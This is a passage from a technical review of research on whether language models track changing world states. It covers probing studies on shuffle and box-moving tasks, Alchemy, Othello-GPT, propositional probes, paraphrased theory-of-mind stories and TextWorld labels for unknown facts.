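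The researchers predicted what probes and copied activations would show under several methods a model might use. If a model applied one shuffle per layer, the number of shuffles it could handle would grow by one with each layer. They found no model that worked this way.

All the models the paper describes used some version of a faster method. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first: (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃) gives the same result as applying the four in order. A model can therefore combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. After *l* layers, a token can cover the last 2ˡ shuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100. The probe results fitted this pattern. With each deeper layer, the probes could read the correct arrangement after sequences roughly twice as long.

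Some models used a partial shortcut, first computing whether the shuffles so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the models then combined the shuffles to find the correct one among the rest. These models usually did worse on longer sequences. Which method a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of the training data.

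Neither study found a model that updates its state one operation at a time. The shuffle models build the complete arrangement in stages and have it available at every token, while the pretrained models that Tang and colleagues studied show no sign of a complete state at any point, or of stages across layers.

#### Does naming the objects explain the difference?

Tang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the wording of the boxes task. Its operations name the objects they affect, and the answer is always a word in the text, so a model can find the relevant mentions and copy from them, with little need to update anything. The code 42315 names no object. To work out which object moves to fourth place, a model has to identify which one was first, and that depends on every earlier shuffle.

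This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways too. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the full arrangement after every shuffle, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, which rarely requires the full state of the world being described. The shuffle models were also trained on hundreds of thousands of sequences of this one task, while Tang and colleagues tested pretrained models without training them on boxes.

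In Oh and Demberg's swap experiment, sentences swapped the items of two boxes without naming the items, and the models still worked out the contents only when asked. This is evidence that naming isn't the whole explanation. But after a single swap, a model only has to look in one other place, so a long series of moves like "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" would be a stronger test. Researchers could run it on pretrained models and on models trained to list every box after every sentence. If only the second group developed a readable full state, the training would matter more than the wording.

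Li, Guo and Andreas themselves leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

### Why the 2021 probes are not comparable

In 2021, Li and colleagues recovered the contents of about three quarters of the beakers in Alchemy. This seems to contradict the failure of the global probes, but the two results come from different kinds of model. Li and colleagues probed BART and T5, which have an encoder, while the global probes were tested on CodeLlama and Llama, decoder-only models that read strictly from left to right.

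An encoder's activations at a beaker's opening description can reflect later instructions, and both the probe and the swap experiment relied on this.

In a decoder-only model, the activations at those words would not depend on the instructions that follow. A probe there could recover only the initial contents, however well the model tracked the beakers, and swapping the activations would change nothing. Any record that a beaker was drained has to be at a later token.

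Even a perfect score on the encoder would not show that it keeps a running state. The encoder has the instructions available from the start, so each beaker's description can collect the instructions that concern that beaker. This would be seven parallel lookups, one per beaker, and would not require going through the instructions in order.

The tests also differ in how much information a probe must find at a single token. The 2021 probe read each beaker's state from that beaker's own tokens, while the global probes had to find the contents of all seven boxes at one token. In a decoder-only model, the closer match to the 2021 probe is a probe at the box numbers in the operations, which has to find the contents of only one box at each token. Those probes had a recall of 29% in CodeLlama and 51% in Llama 3.1 70B, with precision of 13% and 15%, so they did not recover the boxes' contents reliably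 either.

### What a failed linear probe leaves open

The global probes show that a weighted sum of the activations at "the" does not reliably give each object's box number. The model could still hold this information in a form that needs a more complex readout, under different labels, or across several tokens.

Results from Othello-GPT call for caution about the first two possibilities. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelling the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%. Guessing the most common colour for each square and turn gave 61.8%.

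The boxes could be a similar case, which is hard to rule out but should not be assumed. More powerful probes would only partly help, since they may learn to follow the operations themselves. Tang and colleagues tried the other tokens in the question and the period after the last operation, but "the" worked best. Oh and Demberg's experiments help here because copying the full activations at a token requires no assumption about how the model encodes a state. They found that the period after the swap did not carry a complete new state that the answers depended on.

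A model could also keep a running state but sometimes answer without using it. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read from its activations. When researchers altered the board in those activations at that stage of the game, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network apparently had both a record of the board and a quicker way to find some moves. A language model might likewise keep a running state for some things in a text and look up the rest.

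## Changing the wording while keeping the labels

Rewording a text while keeping the simulator's record is a fair test of tracking only if every state label is still correct for the new text. The further the rewording departs from the original, the harder this is to guarantee.

### How a rewording can change a label

Wording can vary at several levels, and a careless change at any of them can alter a label.

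| Level | A safe change | A change that alters a label |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | "bell" becomes "pomelo" | "box" becomes "pantry", and readers assume it is in the kitchen |
| Verbs and sentence patterns | "Remove the car from Box 1" becomes "Take the car out of Box 1" | "Ethan entered the kitchen" becomes "Ethan approached the kitchen" |
| Order of telling | Two facts about the initial state swap places | "Put the peach into Box 0" and "Remove the peach from Box 0" swap places |
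| Genre | A list of facts becomes a story that includes them all | The story adds an event, such as Greg moving from Peru to Italy |
| Language | English becomes Spanish | "Chief" and "manager" both become "jefe" |

Changing the names of objects can change how readers answer a question, because they bring knowledge about objects to the text. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found an example in ToMi, a set of template stories that test whether a reader can work out what each character knows. Oliver and Ethan are in a front yard, and a hat is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and then Oliver moves the hat to a box. Ethan should think the hat is still in the basket, because he didn't see the move. In a small study with 20 people, 80% of answers agreed. When the hat became an apple and the box became a pantry, only 20% did. People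 expect a pantry to be in the kitchen, so they assumed that Ethan saw the apple arrive there. Sclar and colleagues fixed such stories by adding a sentence that gives the location of each container. Numbered boxes avoid the problem because their names don't suggest a location.

Telling a story's events in a different order changes some labels but not others. Suppose a story begins with the apple in Box 3 and then explains how it got there. The final state is the same as in a chronological version, so a question at the end has the same answer. But the sentences no longer follow the order of events, so a researcher who probes the model after every sentence needs new labels.

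### Alchemy in people's words and in a program's

Li and colleagues also trained and tested their linear probe for BART on the template version of Alchemy, so the results can be compared with those for the workers' instructions.

| Instructions | Beakers correct | Whole states correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.0% | 7.55% |
| Written from a template | 88.2% | 35.9% |

On the template text, the probe made fewer than half as many mistakes about individual beakers and got nearly five times as many whole states right. The wording is an obvious explanation, because an instruction like "drain 2 from beaker 3" names the beaker and the amount, while "throw the rest out" leaves the reader to work out both.

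However, the two sets differ in more than wording. Li and colleagues generated the template texts separately rather than rewording the workers' instructions, so the operations may also differ in kind and number, and both would affect the score. On the workers' texts, the probe's error rate was 25.3% for draining, 31.4% for pouring and 33.3% for mixing. It was 11.3% on workers' texts with a single instruction, close to the 11.8% on template text, so if the template sequences were mostly very short, their length alone could explain the whole gap between the two sets.

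The template texts may also contain more beakers that need no tracking. Even on the workers' texts, copying the initial contents and spotting emptied beakers scores 87.6%, close to the probe's 88.2% on template text. The comparison therefore can't show whether clearer wording helped the probe recover real changes.

A better experiment would start from the workers' sequences. A program could compare the states before and after each instruction, work out which operation took place and describe it with the template. The two versions would then have the same events and labels and differ only in wording. Researchers could also train a probe on one version and test it on the other, which Li and colleagues did not do.

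The two kinds of text did differ in where BART stores the information. With template instructions, probes did well not only on the colour word in a beaker's opening description but also on the amount and the words that name the beaker. A probe that reads a single token might therefore work on one kind of text and fail on the other, even if the model represents the state equally well in both.

### New names and sentence patterns in the boxes task

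Kim and Schuster reworded the boxes task in a more controlled way. Their version, AltForms, has new objects, verbs and sentence patterns, and lettered containers instead of numbered boxes. The opening description changes from "Box 0 contains the painting" to "The biscotti is in Container A". The only whole words the two versions share are "the" and "into".

They first used this version to check whether text-davinci-003 was only filling new nouns into the two worked examples in its prompt. They wrote the examples in the AltForms wording and kept the test in the standard wording. Accuracy fell only slightly, and only for boxes affected by more than two operations. It also fell slightly when they removed the examples. The model evidently did not depend on the examples to learn what moving an object does.

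This design cannot introduce wrong labels into the test, because the test text stays the same. But for the same reason, it shows only that the wording of the examples matters little, not how well GPT-3.5 tracks objects in unfamiliar wording.

The fine-tuned T5 was more sensitive to wording. Its accuracy had fallen only slightly when just the object names were new, but it fell much more when the model was trained on the full AltForms wording and tested on the standard one, though T5 still beat the baseline. Most of the drop must therefore come from the new sentence patterns and container labels, or from the combination of changes. T5 failed to beat the baseline only when the test texts also had longer sequences of operations, so changing one thing at a time would not have revealed this failure.

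These results suggest that training on a single wording can make the skill depend on that wording. They don't establish that prompting is more robust than training, because the two models differ greatly in size and in their earlier training data.

### Probes trained on templates and tested on stories

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether probes trained on template sentences still work on freer text. Their world consists of two people. A program randomly gives each person one of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 favourite foods. It then writes six sentences, one for each fact, such as "Greg lives in Peru" and "Laura works as editor".

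GPT-3.5 rewrote each set of sentences as a one-paragraph story and then translated the story into Spanish. Feng and colleagues built the probes from the template texts and tested them on all three versions. They probed Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

#### How the probes put facts together

There are too many possible facts to train a separate probe for each one, so Feng and colleagues split the job into parts:

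1. Four *domain probes* look for names, countries, occupations and foods at every token. Each is a linear probe that picks a value such as "Peru", or "none" if no score exceeds a threshold.
2. A *binding score* measures how strongly the activations at two tokens belong together. If Greg lives in Peru, the score should be higher for "Greg" and "Peru" than for "Laura" and "Peru".
3. For every country, occupation and food found in the text, the program picks the name with the highest binding score and outputs the resulting fact.

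The binding score uses only 50 directions out of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activations. If *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the activations at two tokens, the score is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *z*ₜ,

where *U* contains the 50 directions and *S* determines how much each one counts.

To find these directions, the researchers first altered the activations so that the model could no longer match people to their countries. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, that together restored the correct answers. When they swapped the activations of two names along these directions only, the model swapped the two people's countries in its answers, which shows that it uses this information.

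#### Results on stories and in Spanish

Feng and colleagues compared using the probes with asking the model about each fact. Exact match is the share of texts for which the answer contains all six correct facts and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct facts found by the number of facts in either the answer or the record.

| | Template | Story | Spanish |
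|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, exact match | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Asking the model, exact match | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Probes, Jaccard index | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model, Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

When transferred to stories, the probes get everything right only 55% of the time, but their average Jaccard index is 0.90, so the average over the 45% of stories with a mistake must be about 0.78. Missing one fact gives 5/6, or 0.83, and replacing one fact with a wrong one gives 5/7, or 0.71, so the probes typically make only about one mistake in those stories. A method that finds every word but guesses who it belongs to would get half the facts right and score 3/9, or 0.33.

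Most of the mistakes seem to come from recognising words, and fewer from matching them to people. The table shows how often each domain probe found exactly the right values in a text.

| | Names | Countries | Occupations | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of stories. The complete method was right in 55%, so the matching step would account for the 13-point difference. For Spanish, the figures are 35% and 26%.

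Foods are the weakest category in both versions. A writer can mention food in a story in many ways without using the exact word from the list, and translation adds more. For example, "serrano", which is on the list, can be a chilli or a ham.

#### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

Feng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to preserve the meaning in the Spanish version and to include the given facts in the story, but they report no separate check that it did so. If a story leaves out Laura's job, the probe will get that text wrong even if it decodes the model's representations perfectly.

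Tulu's answers to questions about the stories are an indirect check on whether the rewrites kept the facts. It answered every question correctly for 93% of the stories, which it could rarely do by chance if a fact were missing or changed, because there are so many possible answers. Bad rewrites can therefore explain at most about 7 points of the probes' drop from 97% to 55%. This check is of little use for Spanish, where the model answered every question correctly for only 40% of the texts. Its failures on the rest could be due to bad translations, its weak Spanish or the difficulty of matching Spanish words to English answers.

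Two features of the experiment make its results less general. Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds of the domain probes using separate stories and translations, so the probes had some contact with the new wording. The texts also describe no changes, such as Greg moving or finding a new job, so the experiment tests whether a probe can match people to their attributes across different wordings, but not whether it can track changes.

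#### Order and distracting instructions

The researchers also varied how they presented the facts. Adding words between a person's name and country, as in "Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany", did not make the probes less reliable. The probes also worked with most changes of order, except for a nested arrangement. The model's answers to questions also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so the problem may lie partly in the model's own representation.

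Adding a sentence that changes none of the facts can still greatly change a model's answers. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite." before the template texts, the exact-match score from prompting the model fell from 1.00 to 0.07, while the score from the probes stayed at 0.98. A drop in correct answers after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the facts.

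*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to read which attribute belongs to which entity. It found that the relevant directions vary between contexts in a consistent pattern, so a probe fitted to one kind of text may need adjusting before it works on another. On a test by Feng and colleagues that matches occupations to genders, the new method was right 95% of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype and 94% when it contradicted one. Because that test uses templates, the results don't show whether the method would do better on stories.

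### Holding out one wording at a time

A probe trained on only one wording can learn to detect the words themselves. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) addresses this by using five wordings of the same instruction. It trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each wording has served as the test. It also keeps every test episode out of the training data, whatever the wording.

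The same paper reports how well a probe for a truth-related property transferred to new templates at different depths of a model. Determining the property required combining two facts from the prompt.

| Layer | Score on new templates | Loss compared with familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | near chance | nothing to lose: a newly trained probe also failed |
| 20 | not stated here | 0.285 |
| 28 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

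At layer 28, the probe transferred almost perfectly to new templates. At layers 32, 40 and 42, the scores on new templates were slightly lower, between 0.931 and 0.962. The layer 20 results alone would suggest that this kind of probe is tied to particular wordings.

These prompts do not describe a changing world, but the design would suit the boxes task. Researchers could write five patterns for "move", train a probe on four and test it on the fifth, at every layer. They would then know whether a failure on new wording occurs at every layer or only at some.

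### Ways to produce paraphrases

The methods described so far rely on people who describe what they see, a small set of hand-written patterns, or a language model that rewrites the whole text at once. Sclar and her co-authors developed two methods in which a language model does the writing and its output is checked. In their 2023 study on ToMi, they had a model write many versions of each sentence pattern, then filtered the results. For ExploreToM, the method presented in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model turn a program-generated plot into a story, with a check after every step.

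| Method | How researchers check the labels | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns (AltForms) | They read each pattern once | Few kinds of wording |
| People describe changes they see (Alchemy) | Each writer sees the true states | A vague or mistaken description |
| A model rewrites the whole text (Feng and colleagues) | An instruction to include the facts, with no separate check | Missing, changed or added facts |
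| A model writes sentence patterns (ParaphrasedToMi) | People remove bad patterns | A near-synonym that describes a different event |
| A model fills in a plot (ExploreToM) | A model checks every step, and a person checks a sample | Ambiguities that the checking model misses |

#### A large bank of sentence patterns

Sclar and colleagues created ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, by asking GPT-3 for alternatives to each of ToMi's sentence patterns. In one prompt, they asked for 30 ways of expressing "Abigail exited the bedroom". They removed incorrect paraphrases by hand and kept 172 patterns, including 38 for an object's location and 18 for moving an object.

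Checking patterns is efficient because a good pattern is usually safe to use in every story. The bank allows more than two billion wordings of the seven-sentence story about Oliver and Ethan, which is too many to check, but a person can read 172 patterns in a few minutes.

A single bad pattern also spreads to many stories. One of the patterns that survived the filter for "entered the kitchen" was "approached the kitchen", which describes a different event. Here is a short text with that substitution:

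| Original | Rewrite | Simulator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver entered the kitchen. | Oliver stepped into the kitchen. | Oliver is in the kitchen |
| The apple is in the basket. | The basket contains the apple. | the apple is in the basket |
| Ethan entered the kitchen. | Ethan approached the kitchen. | Ethan is in the kitchen |
| Oliver moved the apple to the box. | Oliver put the apple in the box. | the apple is in the box |

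The first, second and fourth rewrites are fine, but after the third, a careful reader would place Ethan outside the kitchen, although he is still recorded as inside. The mistake also affects a question about what Ethan knows. In the original, he sees Oliver move the apple, so he thinks it is in the box. In the rewrite, he may not have seen anything. A model that distinguishes "entered" from "approached" could therefore lose a point, while one that merely associates Ethan with the kitchen would be marked correct.

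If a program picks at random among the 20 patterns for entering a room, "approached" will occur at least once in nearly a fifth of stories in which people enter rooms four times. Not all of these stories will have a wrong answer, because many questions do not depend on that event.

Other patterns are also doubtful. "Visited the kitchen" could mean that Ethan has already left, and "pushed the apple to the box" could leave the apple beside the box. ToMi uses opinions such as "Oliver loves the hat" as distractions that are not meant to affect the state, but one paraphrase has the form "Oliver is never seen without a hat", which suggests where a hat is.

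The new wording sharply reduced the scores of models trained on the original stories. Textual Time Travel, a network designed for this kind of question, had scored 92.3% on ToMi but lost an average of 54 points. A GPT-3 model trained on ToMi had scored 98.5%. It lost an average of 40 points on questions about false beliefs, such as where Ethan thinks the hat is after it has moved without his knowledge, but still did well on questions about where things really are. The new wording seems to have harmed this model's reasoning about beliefs far more than its tracking of objects.

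Bad labels could account for some of the loss, but a few doubtful patterns are unlikely to explain a drop this large. The wording itself also seems to matter. When Sclar and colleagues gave models one sentence at a time and asked what state resulted, Flan-T5 models did well with the original sentences but poorly with the more florid paraphrases. The models had only one sentence to read, so the difficulty can't have come from keeping track of earlier events.

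#### Filling in a plot and checking each step

A bank of patterns still produces one stiff sentence per event. ExploreToM is designed to produce more natural stories. A program first chooses a sequence of actions, such as entering a room or moving an object, and records the true state and what each character knows. A language model then rewrites the actions one at a time, given the story so far and requests about style, such as turning an action into a conversation.

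After each step, a language model acting as a judge checks whether everything in the record still holds. If it finds a contradiction or an ambiguity, the method discards the rewrite. Because the story grows one action at a time, the events stay in their original order.

Sclar and colleagues measured how well this works by having a person answer 100 questions about 12 of the bare plots and another 100 about 12 of the finished stories. The person's answers matched the labels on 99% of the plot questions and 89% of the story questions. The figures are rough because there were so few stories, but about one label in ten seems to have become wrong or uncertain despite the checks. If so, a perfect reader would score only about 89% on the stories, and a model's loss of a few points after rewording could be entirely due to the labels.

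Accuracy rose by 12 points, to 61% for stories written by Llama 3.1 70B. Sclar and colleagues found that the rewriting sometimes makes the characters' knowledge more explicit, which reveals part of the answer. The selection of plots may also have contributed, because ExploreToM searches for plots that a particular model gets wrong. Some of those failures may depend on the exact wording, in which case almost any rewrite would remove some of them.

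The judge can also make the stories easier. Only 41% of the stories passed all the checks on the first attempt. Rewrites that state every fact plainly are more likely to pass, while a subtle but correct rewrite may fail because the judge misreads it. A stricter judge would remove more wrong labels, but probably also more of the variety that the method is meant to add.

Sclar and colleagues use the finished stories only as training data and test models on the bare plots, whose labels are more reliable. Researchers who want to test models on the stories could have several people answer the same questions, then compare the models' scores only on questions where those people agree with the record. This would again favour the plainer texts.

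## Text that leaves part of the state unsaid

Writers seldom state every fact that a simulator would record. Readers can often infer a missing fact from earlier text, as with "the empty one" in the directions about the three boxes. In other cases, the text leaves the fact open. If a story mentions a closed drawer that nobody opens, for example, the drawer could hold a key or be empty.

When a text leaves a fact open, the correct answer is "unknown", even though the simulator has a definite value for that fact. By contrast, an instruction that depends on context makes a test harder but still has exactly one correct result, so the test's labels remain certain.

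### Instructions that depend on the current state

Kim and Schuster built two context-dependent versions of the boxes task. MoveContents adds instructions like "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" to the usual operations. In one item, Box 2 starts with the tea and Box 6 is empty. After that instruction and "Move the letter from Box 0 to Box 6", Box 6 contains the letter and the tea, although no instruction mentions the tea.

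AmbiRef gives the objects adjectives, so a world can contain both a big brain and a small brain. The program drops the adjective when the box holds only one object of that type. Here is a short text built on this rule:

> Box 1 contains the big brain and the small brain, Box 2 contains the bell, and Box 3 is empty. Move the big brain from Box 1 to Box 3. Move the brain from Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains

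The answer is the bell and the small brain. Both brains started in Box 1, so "the brain from Box 1" is clear only because the previous sentence moved the big one away. A reader who relied on the last sentence containing "small brain" would go back to the opening description and wrongly conclude that the brain is still in Box 1.

Some AmbiRef items are less demanding. In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, the red guitar starts in Box 0 and the blue guitar in Box 2, and the instruction is "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6". The opening description is enough to identify this as the blue guitar. Kim and Schuster do not score such items separately from ones like the brain example.

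On both versions, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) beat the random baseline when few operations had affected a box, but its performance fell rapidly towards the baseline as operations accumulated. GPT-4 did considerably better but also declined. Kim and colleagues' later comparison of models with and without extra code training used only the base version, so it doesn't show whether code training helps with instructions like these.

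The results for fine-tuned T5 are more informative about where the difficulty lies. Although Kim and Schuster trained T5 on texts in the same format as the test, it was slightly less accurate on MoveContents and AmbiRef than on the base version, where it was nearly perfect. It made nearly all its mistakes on examples with context-dependent operations. The model could therefore follow explicit moves in these texts, but had trouble when it needed the current state to understand the next instruction. Some of its mistakes in AmbiRef could be small, since a model that puts a brain in the right box but gives it the wrong adjective gets no credit.

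Such instructions can also form chains. In an item by Fagnou and colleagues, the cigarette starts in Box B. The contents of Box B then go to F, those of F to E, those of E to G, and those of G back to E, with other operations in between. The cigarette ends up in Box E after four moves, and the text mentions it only once, in the opening description.

TextWorld's replies leave out consequences too. Zelinka, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games*, trained networks to update a list of facts after each command. When a player prepares a meal, the ingredients are used up, but the game's reply mentions only the finished meal. A reader has to remember the recipe to know what is gone, and all four networks did relatively poorly on this command. After a "go" command, the reply describes the new room without mentioning the old one. A network that saw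 only the command and the reply did badly on "go" commands, while those that also received the earlier facts did well.

### Sets of possible states

When the context doesn't settle a fact, the correct label has to describe what a reader can know. Li and colleagues took their approach from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to a listener's information. Irene Heim developed an early version, and Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed another.

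An information state *I*, the set of all states compatible with the text so far, gives every possible fact φ one of three values:

- *I*(φ) = true if φ holds in every state in *I*,
- *I*(φ) = false if φ holds in no state in *I*,
- *I*(φ) = unknown if φ holds in some states in *I* but not in others.

A world might contain a chest, a key and an apple. The key is either in the chest or not, and the apple is in the chest, somewhere else, or eaten, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible states before the text begins. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out four of them. In both remaining states, the key is in the chest and the apple isn't, so "the key is in the chest" is true and "the apple is in the chest" is false. The apple has been eaten in one state but not the other, so "the apple has been eaten" is unknown.

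An operation changes every state in the set and removes those in which it would have been impossible:

*I*ᵢ = { f(*s*, oᵢ) : *s* is in *I*ᵢ₋₁ and oᵢ is possible in *s* }.

Suppose the three-box text had opened with only "The key and the watch are in Box 1", leaving out the apple. The apple could then be in any of the three boxes, so there would be three possible states. "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" changes all three but rules out none. "Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 3" is possible in only one of them, so the reader learns both where the apple is and where it was before. A researcher therefore has to cut off the text at the moment the label describes. Otherwise, an encoder that reads the whole text at once could use a later sentence to correctly recover a fact labeled unknown.

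Labeling each fact as true, false or unknown does not capture everything in an information state. Suppose the text establishes that the key is in either the drawer or the chest. "The key is in the drawer" and "the key is in the chest" are both unknown, just as they would be if the key could be anywhere in the house. The labels do not record that one of the two statements must be true.

Probabilities give a finer description than true, false and unknown. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which examines a transformer trained on poker games, defines the belief state as *b*(*s*) = P(*s* | *H*), the probability of each state given the history *H*. Adding up *b*(*s*) over the states in which φ holds gives the probability of φ. A fact is true if its probability is 1, false if it is 0, and unknown otherwise. But these probabilities depend on how often each state occurs, which a story usually doesn't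 specify.

### What a player can know before entering the kitchen

In a hypothetical TextWorld game, the player starts in a bedroom with a closed drawer and an exit to the east. The simulator's record also includes a key in the drawer and, to the east, a kitchen with an apple in a closed fridge. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) gives an example of how the game might describe the kitchen. The description mentions a fridge and an exit to the west, along with some chatter, but not whether the fridge is open. The table gives the labels that follow from the text alone, assuming the game lists every visible object in a room.

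| Fact | Simulator's record | In the bedroom | On entering the kitchen | After opening the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer is in the bedroom | true | true | true | true |
| The apple is on the bedroom floor | false | false | false | false |
| The fridge is in the kitchen | true | unknown | true | true |
| The fridge is open | false, until the player opens it | unknown | unknown | true |
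| The apple is in the fridge | true | unknown | unknown | true |
| The key is in the drawer | true | unknown | unknown | unknown |

An experienced player would probably infer one of the unknowns. TextWorld lists the contents of open containers, so a fridge with no listed contents is likely closed or empty. Whether the text conveys this depends on how much we assume the reader knows about the game.

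The difference between the record and the labels also matters when researchers use the record as input. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (2020) includes a game-playing agent that receives the complete record. Its performance is a rough upper limit for other agents, because no facts are hidden from it.

### A trained model as the source of labels

The TextWorld engine can fill in the second column of the table, but not the columns to its right. Li and colleagues considered assuming that a player knows only about things they have seen or directly affected, but decided against it because the generated worlds have a lot in common. Someone who has played many games, or a language model trained on many transcripts, may be able to predict where the fridge is before reaching the kitchen.

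They trained a second BART model, the labeller, to take this into account:

1. They collected transcripts separate from those used to train the probe and the language model, along with the engine's full record for each.
2. They trained the labeller to read a transcript and write out every true fact and every false fact at its end, including facts the player could not have observed.
3. They used its confidence on other transcripts to assign the labels. If its probability for a fact fell below a threshold τ, they marked the fact as unknown.

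The reasoning is that a model can learn to predict confidently the facts that the transcript reveals or that hold in nearly every game, but cannot reliably predict the rest. If the apple is in the fridge in half of the games that fit a transcript, the labeller should give that location a probability of about 0.5.

This weakens the claim that a simulated world provides exact labels. The engine's record of the apple is exact, but "unknown" now means that a particular network was unsure. The label could change with more training data or a different threshold, and Li and colleagues do not report the value of τ or how accurate the labeller was. The engine's record can't be used to check these labels, because every fact in it is true or false.

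The labels can also be systematically wrong. Suppose the apple starts in the fridge in 19 of 20 games, and the threshold is 0.9. While the player was still in the bedroom, a well-calibrated labeller would give "the apple is in the fridge" a probability of 0.95 and label it "true". That label would be wrong in the twentieth game, and in the other 19 the text would not yet have established where the apple was. Under the definition of an information state, a fact is true only if it holds in every compatible state, however rare the exceptions.

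One of the two models Li and colleagues probed was also a BART, so it and the labeller may make errors on the same parts of a transcript, such as directions between rooms. If the labeller has low confidence in a direction that the text does establish, it labels that direction "unknown", and a probe that also fails to find the direction could be marked correct.

Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a more detailed set of scores. For true facts, they computed precision against the engine's record but recall only against the facts that the labeller marked as true. The labeller's mistakes therefore don't affect precision, and the probe doesn't lose recall for missing true facts that the labeller marked as unknowable. The BART probe's precision was 95.1% and its recall 98.1%. But a lucky guess about an unopened fridge still counts as correct for precision, so these scores don't show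 whether the probe can distinguish what the player knows from what happens to be true.

The labeller may affect fewer facts than the kitchen example suggests because, as Kim and Schuster point out, the probe was tested only on entities the text mentions. If the player is still in the bedroom and the transcript hasn't mentioned a fridge, the test doesn't include the fridge. The remaining unknown facts concern things the player has encountered, such as whether an old key fits a door.

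### Rules based on what the player has seen

TextWorld can also track what a player has observed. Zelinka and colleagues used this to build a dataset of more than 300,000 game steps. For each step, they distinguish the full graph, which contains every fact in the engine's record, from the seen graph, which contains only the facts the player has observed. When the player enters a shed, for example, the seen graph gains the shed's location, the workbench and the closed toolbox, but not the toolbox's contents.

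The seen graph gives an exact list of facts the player has observed to be true. By itself, it doesn't distinguish false statements from unknown ones, because both are missing from the list. A further rule could separate them, for example by marking "the apple is in the fridge" as false if the player has opened the fridge and found no apple, and as unknown if the fridge has stayed closed.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule like this to questions about 30 TextWorld environments. Each question comes with a list of actions the player must have taken to be able to answer it, such as reaching a room or opening a container. If the player has not taken them, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable".

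The differences between the methods' results make their assumptions clear. The last column of this table allows any state that fits the text, with no assumptions about how often that state occurs in the game.

| Situation | Learned labeller | Rule based on what the player has seen | All states that fit the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player put the apple in the fridge and left | true, if it reads the transcript correctly | true | true |
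| The fridge is in the kitchen in every game, but the player is still in the bedroom | probably true | unknown | unknown |
| The apple is in the fridge in 19 of 20 games, and the fridge is closed | true or unknown, depending on the threshold | unknown | unknown |
| A note places the key in the drawer or the chest, and the drawer is empty | true, if it has learned to make this inference | unknown | true |

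The second row depends on which worlds we count as possible. If we allow every logically consistent world, as Li and colleagues' definition does, the fridge could be anywhere. If we allow only worlds the generator can produce, the fridge must be in the kitchen. The labeller roughly follows the generator, so the labels do not quite match the definition.

The hand-written rule is better for testing what a text conveys, because anyone can inspect it and it gives the same label every time. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it misses facts that follow by elimination. In a small world, a program could avoid this by listing every possible state and removing those that conflict with the text. The labeller is better for studying what a model predicts based on many similar games, but researchers should then describe the labels as predictions.

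#### When "non-answerable" is the easy answer

Even an exact rule can produce misleading scores. Liu and colleagues had language models play the games and then answer questions about them. The table shows the percentages of tasks the models completed and questions they answered correctly. The open models' prompts included their full history.

| Model | Tasks completed | Location questions | Direction questions | Questions about properties | All questions |
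|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 53.1 | 27.6 | 54.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 53.3 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 63.4 | 58.9 | 43.7 | 58.6 |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but scored highest on the questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well a model understands its environment. But a model that visits fewer rooms gets more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable", and Liu and colleagues found that models often got questions about directions and connections right by giving this answer. Qwen3-32B may have scored higher partly because it saw less of the house.

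Researchers could avoid this by giving every model the same transcripts and reporting the scores for answerable and non-answerable questions separately. A model that always answered "non-answerable" would then score 0% on the answerable questions and 100% on the rest.

### Looking for "unknown" inside a model

A model might answer "unknown" without storing that label anywhere. It may instead look up facts when a question arrives and answer "unknown" when it finds none.

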